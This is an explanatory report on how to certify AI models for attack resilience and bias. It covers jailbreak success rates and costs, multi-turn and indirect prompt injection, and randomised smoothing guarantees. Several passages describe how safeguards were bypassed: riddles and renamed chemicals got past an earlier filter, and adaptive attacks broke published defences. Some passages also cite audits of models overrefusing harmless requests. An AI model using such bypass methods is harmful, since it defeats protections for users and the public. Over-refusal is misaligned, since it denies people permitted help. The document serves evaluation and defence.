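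The same calculation is impossible for the baseline. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7 percent of safe answers would flag at least that share even if every answer were safe, yet it flagged only 20.1 percent of the baseline answers. It must therefore wrongly flag safe answers to plain requests less often than it flagged safe answers in its own test. Using one judge for both measurements makes them comparable only if it errs equally often in both. It probably did not, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the judge. Measuring that part would require human labels for both sets of answers.

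Other judges have similar problems. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four models had given under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four established judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was hard because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. But flagged answers are the ones counted as successes when an attack's success rate is calculated. Attacks that make thousands of attempts benefited most from the judges' errors, because among so many answers a judge will eventually mistake a harmless one for a success.

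Results also vary with the choice of judge. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two judges differed by about 30 percentage points on how often attacks succeeded against the same two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between judges and therefore reports results under several. An assessor could do the same, but it would be more informative to have people label a random sample of the certified chatbot's answers, with and without jailbreaks, and to publish the judge's error rates for each group.

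### The AI Security Leaderboard: what a reliable jailbreak costs

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate leaves out the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) illustrates this with two models that attacks always break, although one takes ten times as much work, measured in computing operations. Davies measures effort in time instead in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about attacks on leading systems. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, though every system eventually broke.

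FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures effort in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of four leading models in July 2026 across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted universal jailbreaks, which are reusable techniques that obtain harmful help with at least 75 percent of the 72 test requests in a domain. An attacker needs such a technique to get many answers, for instance on every stage of making a weapon.

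The team collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. Software assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. Running all of them on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each on eight requests per domain. It tested those that worked on at least half on 24 different requests, then ran those that again worked on at least half on the full set.

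| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Without jailbreaks, all four models refused nearly every request. The main exception was Grok 4.5, which answered 7 of 36 technical radiological and nuclear requests at least once in ten tries. Large differences appeared only under attack. Jailbreaking either of the two strongest models would cost over 240 times as much as jailbreaking Grok and about 50 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini.

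Nobody found a universal jailbreak for those two models, so the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the expected cost of finding one. If none of n random candidates works, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in n would, which sets the minimum expected cost. The limit is the same for Claude and GPT, and also for Grok and Gemini in biology, where no universal jailbreak was found either. Because the limit depends on how much FAR.AI tested, it cannot show which of the two leading models is stronger.

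The lower figures also depend on how one calculates them. The $58 is simply what FAR.AI spent on attacking Grok divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay for a first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

The estimate assumes an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. It also discounts near-duplicates, so 63 variations on one idea do not count as 63 separate weaknesses. The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak is $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, excluding biology. An attacker who skips the quick check on eight requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

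The ranking of the domains depended on the settings Timm and colleagues used, but the ranking of the models did not. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in cyber, its weakest domain. In the more careful estimate, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. These dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. A certificate could reasonably use them to put models into broad bands, but printing "$58" as though it were a market price would be misleading.

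The launch statement also wrongly claims that an attack developed for $58 extracted harmful information in every domain. In the paper, a jailbreak counts as universal if it passes in one domain, and none passed in biology against Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI's judge flags answers less readily than the one MLCommons used. On 600 answers that people had labelled, it wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The true miss rate may be somewhat higher, because reviewers re-examined only the labels that differed from the judge's verdicts, which could only bring the two closer. Before that review, the measured miss rate was 28.5 percent. Neither the judge nor the reviewers checked whether the harmful answers were technically correct.

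### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. It requires a model's safeguards to stop all known or easily discovered versions of the listed jailbreaks from reliably obtaining harmful help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues set the standard at a level developers can reach with publicly described defences that competitors already use.

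The standard is designed so that a model that fails it has weaknesses that better engineering would have prevented, but a model that meets it may still be insecure. Version 1.0 leaves out some of the most powerful attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public purchasing. The standard would also work as a pass mark for certificates, provided they stated next to the word "pass" that these attacks were not tested.

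A pass or fail result also shows little about how serious a particular jailbreak is. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has proposed a severity rating similar to the scores used for software flaws. The rating is based on how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. A certificate that included this rating could distinguish a jailbreak that produces insults from one that produces weapon designs.

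### One chatbot, two measures

Suppose an assessor sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests and it answers 960 of them safely. The assessor then applies ten known jailbreaks to every request, making 10,000 attempts at 5 cents each, and the chatbot answers 9,100 of these safely. Its share of safe answers falls from 96 to 91 percent. This resilience gap of 5 percentage points is far smaller than the average in the AILuminate test.

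*TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost of a successful jailbreak by dividing the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. Here, with an average cost of $0.05 per attempt and a 9% success rate, that is about 56 cents.

Neither figure depends on how the 900 unsafe answers are spread over the ten jailbreaks. One jailbreak might account for 800 of them and so work on 80 percent of the requests. An attacker who tries the jailbreaks in random order, with eight requests each, will need to try 5.5 of them on average to find the strong one, which costs $2.20. Confirming it on another 100 requests costs $5, so the attacker gets a universal jailbreak, by FAR.AI's definition, for about $7.

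Alternatively, each of the ten jailbreaks might work on 90 requests. None would then be close to universal, and the chatbot would look as strong as Claude and GPT do on the leaderboard. But someone who wants an answer to just one harmful request can try all ten for 50 cents. If the jailbreaks succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61 percent.

| | One strong jailbreak | Ten weak jailbreaks |
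|---|---|---|
| Resilience gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Average cost of an unsafe answer | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| Cost of a universal jailbreak | About $7 | None found |
| Chance that a given request succeeds within ten attempts | 82% | 61% |

The two measures therefore suit different harms. The share of safe answers is more relevant to self-harm, where a single unsafe answer can be disastrous. The cost of a universal jailbreak is more relevant to building a weapon, which takes many answers. A chatbot used by the general public needs both measures.

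Success rates per attempt are easy to misread for the same reason. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt at 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7 and 6.2 percent. These rates are low for a single attempt, but attackers can try hundreds of times.

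The attacker's skill also matters a great deal. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model. Overall, 2.8 percent of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least.

### Single messages and longer conversations

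AILuminate's draft tests single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and the chatbot gives one answer. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the chatbot's answers, as a real attacker probably would.

The most detailed comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, with about 30,000 single messages and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against some of these models.

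| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |

For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points, and not always in the same direction. Attacks on Amazon's Nova Lite succeeded 35 points less often in conversation than with single messages. A single-turn result therefore cannot replace a multi-turn one, or even set a best case for it.

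It is more certain that these differences exist than how large they are. AILuminate compares the same requests with and without jailbreaks, but Cisco compared two separate collections of attacks, and one may be harder for a given model to resist. The multi-turn figures also come from an average of fewer than 100 conversations per model. All the models in the study now have newer versions.

Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower when the model was set to reason before answering. Deployers choose such settings, and users normally cannot see them. Cisco also tested the models without the instructions and filters that a deployer would add in a finished product. A certificate that gives only the model's name and version could therefore describe a much safer or much less safe system than the one people use, so it also has to record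 the settings, instructions and filters.

### Prompt injection in agents

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. When a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks such as reading email or booking travel, the user may be the victim of indirect prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of prompt injection in which a user tries to get round the safety rules.

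The assessor has to check what the agent did and whose instructions it followed. Forwarding a file or paying a bill is harmless if the user wants it but harmful if a stranger arranged it, so asking whether the answer is safe works poorly as a test here. Checking records of the agent's actions can often be more reliable than having a judge read text, although the assessor needs to give the agent realistic tools and accounts to use.

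Testers have begun to report the two risks separately. Gray Swan has its own benchmark for indirect prompt injection. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from another security vendor, give one score for common jailbreaks and injections and another for multi-step tasks by agents. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that a group there is working on a reliability standard for agents. MLCommons' published jailbreak benchmark covers only chatbots, so a good resilience gap is almost no evidence about whether a stranger's email could take control of a product that can act on a user's behalf.

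## The defences in place and what mathematical guarantees add

An accuracy drop or a resilience gap is valid only for the defences that were running during the test. If a deployer later removes a filter to save money, the certificate no longer describes the product. For each defence, the entry should therefore give its type, whether it was on during the test, what drawbacks it has for ordinary users, and whether the assessor tried attacks designed to get round it. Some classifiers also have a robustness guarantee, which belongs in the same entry along with its limits.

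### Types of defence and what they cost

Adversarial training is a common defence for image classifiers. The developer attacks the model with altered pictures during training and teaches it the right answers for them. Chatbots often have filters, separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block anything that looks harmful. Monitoring means looking for signs of misuse across a user's requests, and a rate limit caps how many requests a user can send.

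Adversarial training is part of the model, so nobody can switch it off, but a deployer can remove any of the other three. Rate limits also complicate testing. An assessor who needs to send 10,000 requests in a day may have to ask the developer to lift the limit. The result then applies to the model without the limit, and the certificate should record that.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), also lists access safeguards, which keep attackers out of the system, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other defences effective as new attacks appear. An assessor can check that a maintenance plan exists, but not how well the developer will follow it, so the certificate entry should describe the plan without scoring it.

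Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and filters refuse some harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried out a new filter for Anthropic's models on a month of real traffic. It would have refused 0.05 percent of requests, including those it was right to refuse. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, report that a different defence raised one model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 9.6 to 19.6 percent. But they deliberately used requests that resemble harmful ones, so the results of the two studies are not comparable. A certificate has to state which kind of requests its refusal rate comes from.

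### Adaptive attacks

Anthropic's previous filter shows why assessors need adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. One part checked the user's request and another checked the chatbot's answer, but neither checked the two together. Attackers got past the second part by having the model answer in riddles, or replace the names of dangerous chemicals with those of harmless ones, so that the answer looked innocent by itself. Jailbreaks collected before the filter existed might well not include this trick, because nobody had needed it, so testing with only those jailbreaks would have made the filter look stronger than it was. The new filter checks each answer together with the request.

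*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, provides the broadest evidence. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Spotlighting puts markers around text from outside sources so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1 percent of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95 percent. MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injected instructions. The success rate against it was 2 percent for fixed attacks and 96 percent for adaptive ones. Of the four filters tested, the most resistant still let through 71 percent of the attacks.

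These rates show that someone can break the defences, but not how easily. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power, and when their software attacked filters, it could see how confident the filter was, which real attackers usually cannot. However, the human attackers in their public contest had much less information and still beat every defence they faced. In one subset of the tests, the software succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the more than 500 contestants together succeeded in every case.

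Bayoumi and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, a small language model that rewrites its request up to ten times. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, first with one fixed prompt per request and then with up to ten attempts. The reminder is a note about safety placed after the user's message. The layered defence uses spotlighting and the reminder, then has the model check its own answer.

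| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 47.7 |
| Reminder | 23.3 | 60.3 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Spotlighting | 20.3 | 56.7 | 7.0 | 31.3 |
| Layered | 9.7 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

On Qwen, the layered defence cut the attack success rate by 71 percent in the fixed test but by only 39 percent when the attacker had ten attempts. On Llama, the reminder and spotlighting had almost the same results in the fixed test, so a deployer who had only those results would not know that spotlighting was about twice as easy to beat.

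Most of the increase came from making repeated attempts rather than from adapting to the model's replies. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, fixed prompts succeeded on 11. The attacker with ten attempts succeeded on 48, and on 41 when it could not see the replies. The attacker had no description of the defence, and one that did might do better. Both models are small, and larger ones may be better at checking their own answers.

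A long list of defences is weak evidence of protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports on six safeguards that did not use a separate guard model. With five of them, attacks succeeded about as often as with no safeguard. Bayoumi and colleagues found that adding the reminder to spotlighting improved the result on Qwen by only about 2 points in the fixed test, whereas checking the answer as well improved it by nearly 9.

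Some defences resist attacks better. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), paid attackers who could keep refining their attempts succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against GPT-5-Mini. The figure fell to 11.7 percent after the model was given extra training to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, and to 7.1 percent when a monitor on its output was also added.

Anthropic's new filter also did well. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. They had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous filter in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, so luck could explain the improvement. An intermediate version also survived the same kind of contest, but experts working outside the contest then used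 automated tools to help find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, but it would belong in the main entry of a certificate.

Adaptive testing does not have to take much computing power. Bayoumi and colleagues ran all their main attacks in about 165 hours on one consumer graphics card. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends making adaptive attacks, which take account of the defence, a standard part of testing. It saves effort by trying existing attacks first and using adaptive ones only where those fail. A certificate should give the number of attempts allowed, what the attackers knew about the defence, and whether they were people or software. If the assessor tried no adaptive attacks, they should state this in the entry, because a good result against existing attacks alone is weak evidence.

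### Randomised smoothing

A robustness guarantee avoids the problem of choosing attacks, because it covers every change to the input below a stated size. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading methods for changes measured by ℓ2 distance. One is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that it uses:

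1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.
2. Have the model classify every copy, and take the most common answer as the result of the vote.
3. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and took a cautious estimate, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of being too high.
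4. If p is above one half, calculate the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The vote gives the same answer for every picture closer than R to the original.

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. On a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

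The proof limits how much an attacker can change the vote. Changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same distance. Cohen and colleagues show that after a shift of length s, the worst possible classifier still gives the original answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers this probability from 90 percent to 75 percent at worst. A shift of 0.64 could lower it to 50 percent, and the original answer might lose the vote.

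In the example, p is the cautious estimate. If 90 percent of 100,000 copies agree, p is slightly below 0.9 and the radius is about 0.63. With only 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.55.

The guarantee applies to the result of the vote, not to the model's answer to a single picture. A product that skips the vote to save time has no guarantee, so the certificate has to record whether the product uses the vote. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests, voting with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture, but 12 percent of the votes were too close to give an answer. With 10,000 copies, only 1 percent were too close.

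### What the radius covers

A distance of 0.64 equals 163 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. Within that distance, an attacker could change one colour value by up to 163 steps, or 100 values by about 16 steps each. If the attacker changed every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture equally, each could change by about 0.4 of a step. The standard ImageNet attack changes each value by up to 4 steps, nearly ten times as much, so a guarantee with this radius does not cover it.

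The guarantee also does not cover rotations. Turning a picture by a few degrees moves nearly every edge in it, which can change thousands of colour values by large amounts. A person still sees the same object, but the new picture is far outside the radius. The formula does not apply to jailbreaks, because a sentence has no colour values to add noise to. Some researchers have derived guarantees for text that hold up to a set number of edits, but an attacker can exceed that number by rewriting the whole request as a scene in a novel.

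Guarantees can also reduce accuracy a lot. The table shows ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues and from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The LipNeXt model uses the other leading method. Its scores for each class cannot change faster than a fixed limit as the picture changes, so the gap between the top two scores gives the radius directly, with no vote and no chance that the guarantee is wrong. The last column gives the percentage of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

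| Method | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct and guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 2.0 | 57 | 19 |
| Randomised smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44 | 12 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 1, the newer LipNeXt model does worse on both measures than the smoothed model of 2019, although it improves on earlier models of its kind. It got 59 percent of ordinary pictures wrong, compared with 43 percent for the smoothed model. Either error rate would be too high for most consumer products.

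### Whether a guarantee makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that robustness guarantees do not yet make a model secure, mainly because the radius is the distance within which the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose an attacker has already altered a picture of a stop sign so that the model sees a speed limit, and 90 percent of the noisy copies are also classified as a speed limit. The wrong answer then gets the same radius of 0.64 as a right one. They also imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same answer, with 75 percent of the vote. At σ = 0.5, it would have a guaranteed radius of 0.34 for every picture and still be useless.

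A certificate can avoid part of this problem, because the assessor knows the right answers for the test pictures and can limit the count to answers that are both correct and guaranteed, as in the table. But nobody knows the right answers for the pictures users send in. A large radius for one of these pictures does not show that the answer is right or that the picture is untouched.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can make changes the guarantee does not cover, and that a deployer who hears the word "guaranteed" may neglect other defences. They call the danger "security theater". The first point follows from the mathematics. The second is a prediction about behaviour that the paper does not test experimentally, but it is plausible enough that a certificate should never use the word "guarantee" without stating the guarantee's limits.

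The obvious reply, which they acknowledge, is that partial protection is better than none. Guarantees also hold, within their limits, against attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no attack test can show. The Xiao model's accuracy under attack kept falling as testers tried harder, but no new attack can lower the 37 percent in the table, barring software errors and the small chance of error in the vote. PROSAC, by contrast, covers one known attack method at a time.

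A model's true robustness is at most its accuracy under attack and at least its guaranteed share. If a smoothed model scored 50 percent under the best available attack and had a guaranteed share of 37 percent for the same size of change, its true accuracy against the strongest possible attacker would be between 37 and 50 percent, give or take sampling error. A certificate should print both figures where both exist.

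### What to publish and what to withhold

Attackers can also read a public certificate. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, found that publishing the guarantees for individual inputs can help attackers, and advised keeping them confidential. Publishing the exact wording of a filter's instructions could help attackers in a similar way. The overall share of test pictures with a guarantee should be much safer to publish, because it does not reveal the radius of any particular picture.

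But if everything about a defence is secret, outsiders have to take the developer's word for it. Secrecy may also protect less than developers hope. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, relies on a prompt that attackers are not supposed to know. Their attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95 percent with it. They recommend that companies give human testers the details of any defence in the system, since real attackers may eventually work them out.

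A certificate can handle this with two tiers. The public sees the type of each defence and the results, and the assessor also sees the details. The AI Security Institute similarly accepts that developers need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone, and suggests publishing the case for a system's safeguards, redacted if necessary. The table shows how the entry might look for the layered defence on Qwen.

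| Item | Public | Confidential, for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Safety instructions around the request, and a check of the answer | Exact wording of the instructions and the check |
| On during the test | Yes, both | Settings and logs |
| Cost | Refuses 19.6% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (9.6% without the defence) | Each request and reply |
| Fixed attacks | 9.7% succeed (34.0% without the defence) | The prompts used |
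| Adaptive attacks | 45.0% succeed within ten attempts (74.3% without the defence); attacker software had no description of the defence | The successful attacks |
| Guarantee | None | None |

For a classifier with a guarantee, the last row would show the public the share of test pictures it classifies correctly with a guarantee, the radius and the distance measure. The assessor would keep the radius for each picture private.

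This arrangement still requires the public to trust the assessor, who could make mistakes or leak the confidential file. A second tester could help catch mistakes, but sharing the file would increase the risk of a leak. Bayoumi and colleagues limit access to the 664 attacks that beat their defended models by giving them only to researchers who ask, along with a record of which defence each attack was written for.

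## Known bias, and how face verification is already certified for it

The bias entry in a certificate has to show how a model's results differ between groups of people, and which conditions, such as an attack, can make the difference larger. Producing this entry for general chatbots is still largely a research problem. But since 2024 there has been a certification scheme covering attacks, accuracy and bias for face verification, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

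### Choosing a group measure

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide which customers may pay in instalments. An assessor can compare two groups of customers by three rates:

- The selection rate is the share of all applicants that the model accepts.
- The false rejection rate is the share it turns away among those who would have repaid.
- The false acceptance rate is the share it accepts among those who would not have repaid.

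The table shows a test with 100 applicants from each group. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 30 would.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, would repay | 54 of 60 | 27 of 30 | |
| Accepted, would not repay | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 | |
| Selection rate | 58% | 34% | 24 points |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The model has the same false acceptance and false rejection rates in both groups, yet it accepts far more people from group A. If b is the share of a group that would repay, the group's selection rate is b × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − b) × false acceptance rate. The selection rates therefore differ by the difference in b times (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate), here 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A perfect model would widen this gap to 0.3. The gap is zero only if both groups repay equally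 often or the model does no better than chance.

The developer could instead accept 46 people from each group. Even if the developer knew exactly who would repay, it would then have to reject 14 people in group A who would repay and accept 16 in group B who would not. The selection rates would be equal, but the false rejection rates would be 23 percent in group A and zero in group B.

The certificate therefore has to name its measure and give the reason for choosing it. Selection rates matter most if the difference in repayment itself reflects past discrimination. In some uses, the law may determine the choice. Selection rates are of little use for face verification, because the system should accept everyone who is who they claim to be. Its errors are false rejections, which lock people out of their own accounts, and false acceptances, which let strangers in. If a developer makes the match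 less strict for a group with many false rejections, impostors will find it easier to get into that group's accounts.

Experts do not agree on one definition of fairness either. Freiberger and Buchmann interviewed 14 specialists in language models and fairness, nine of whom said fairness depends on what the model is used for. Four understood fairness as equal selection rates among people who are alike in relevant respects. Five thought a model was fair if its answer stayed the same when only the person's group changed. "Tested for bias" on a certificate could mean either of these, or something else.

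### Bias that appears only under attack

Suppose a model classifies 95 percent of clean pictures correctly for group A and 93 percent for group B. Under attack, its accuracy falls to 70 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| Accuracy under attack | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Accuracy drop | 25 points | 43 points | 18 points |

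A test on clean pictures alone would show almost no bias. A test under attack could also miss the bias if it did not measure each group separately. If nine in ten test pictures came from group A, the attack would lower overall accuracy from 94.8 to 68 percent, close to group A's own result.

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) calls this robustness bias and explains it by the distance between a picture and the model's decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. Two groups can both be on the right side of the boundary, with one much closer to it. In the paper's toy example, a classifier gets every case right, but an attacker with a fixed budget can change the answer for 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. A different boundary exposes 30 percent of each group, but a developer who looks only at clean accuracy has no reason to prefer it,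 because both boundaries classify every case correctly.

Their measure counts only the pictures that the model classifies correctly when clean. It is the difference between the two groups in the share of these pictures that are farther from the boundary than a given budget. In the worked example, the shares are 70/95, or 74 percent, and 50/93, or 54 percent, so the robustness bias is 20 points. This is close to the gap in the table because clean accuracy is nearly equal in the two groups. If it were not, the two figures could differ considerably, and a certificate would need to show which one it gives.

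Nanda and colleagues tested this by training several image models to estimate people's age group from UTKFace, a collection of face pictures labelled by age, gender and race. The exact distance to the nearest picture that changes the answer is too hard to compute for such models, so they used two attacks to estimate it, and randomised smoothing to find a distance within which the answer could not change. With smoothing, pictures of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 tended to be less robust in every model, while pictures of Asian people and of children under 15 were more robust. Other age groups did well in some models and badly in others, so robustness depends on the model as well as the data.

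The attacks identify disadvantaged groups more reliably than smoothing does. Nanda and colleagues tested both methods on a simple model for which they could calculate the distances exactly. Across 151 groups of pictures from five collections, each attack matched the exact calculation on the direction of the bias 125 times. Smoothing matched it 101 times, and guessing would match it about half the time. An assessor comparing groups should therefore not rely on guaranteed radii alone.

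Five of the models had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and these already showed robustness bias after a single pass through the face pictures. A model trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage, when it was still close to guessing. A deployer who adapts an existing model may therefore inherit a bias that would not be visible in the deployer's own training data.

### Unequal protection in language models

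Bias in a chatbot can put people at risk who don't use it. Someone can use a jailbreak to make the chatbot write abuse about a group, and it may refuse more reliably for some groups than for others. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 43,961 jailbreaks in English and Portuguese, aimed at 16 groups. A language model wrote each jailbreak by combining a hateful text, one of many invented settings and one of four strategies. The defence rate is the share of jailbreaks that did not produce the abuse.

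Within a single model, the defence rate differed by as much as 42 percentage points between groups. The table shows how far each group's rate was from the average, in percentage points, for the seven groups that could be compared in both languages.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
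| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

A small gap between groups can also mean that a model protects all of them poorly. The smallest Qwen model protected all groups almost equally because it resisted only 2 percent of the jailbreaks overall. The largest resisted 16 percent overall, but 31 percent for Black people and only 7 to 8 percent for people with mental or physical disabilities. The gap was wider even though the largest model protected every group at least as well as the smallest model's average. As with the accuracy drop, the certificate has to print the rate for each group next to the gap.

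Brito and colleagues used the same four attack strategies for every group, but drew a separate set of 2,000 hateful texts for each group and language, so their description of the attacks as identical is only partly true. If the texts about one group were milder or harder to recognise as hateful, part of the difference between groups would come from the texts. Their margin of at most 2.5 points does not account for this or for errors by the judge, a majority vote of three language models that agreed with human labels in 90.5 percent of cases. Neither seems likely to explain a gap of 42 points, but either could change the order of groups that are close together.

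The study also had no harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused to discuss disability at all would have a perfect defence rate for disabled people. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, tested both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. It too found disabled people the least protected, and found models overcautious with harmless requests about prominent groups. Raw refusal rates can mislead because a test set may contain more toxic requests about one group than about another. A certificate should therefore give each group's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately.

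Further training can raise low defence rates. Brito and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of good and bad answers, leaving out everything about Native Americans, and its defence rate for that group still rose from 32 to 73 percent. The test included no harmless requests, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

When Freiberger and Buchmann did their interviews, there was no established way to certify a language model for fairness. They drew up six criteria with 18 subdivisions, covering the certification process, governance, data, project planning, modelling and evaluation, and operation. The criteria are a sensible list of what to examine, but they include no test set or pass mark. Freiberger and Buchmann also warn that computing fairness measures from a model's outputs does not by itself make a system fair, since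 such an audit does not examine how the developer works and usually leaves out people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

### Missing data, small groups and other languages

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. A deployer seldom knows its users' skin tone or whether they have a disability, and many users would not want to say. An assessor can recruit volunteers and ask them, which is expensive, or use a labelled dataset such as UTKFace, though Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that UTKFace's fixed categories for race and gender describe people crudely.

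Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. With 50 people in each group, the 20-point gap in the worked example would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 39 points. An assessor could not distinguish the clean gap of 2 points from zero. Assessors who can find only a few people from a group should print the number tested next to the result, or state that the group was too small to test.

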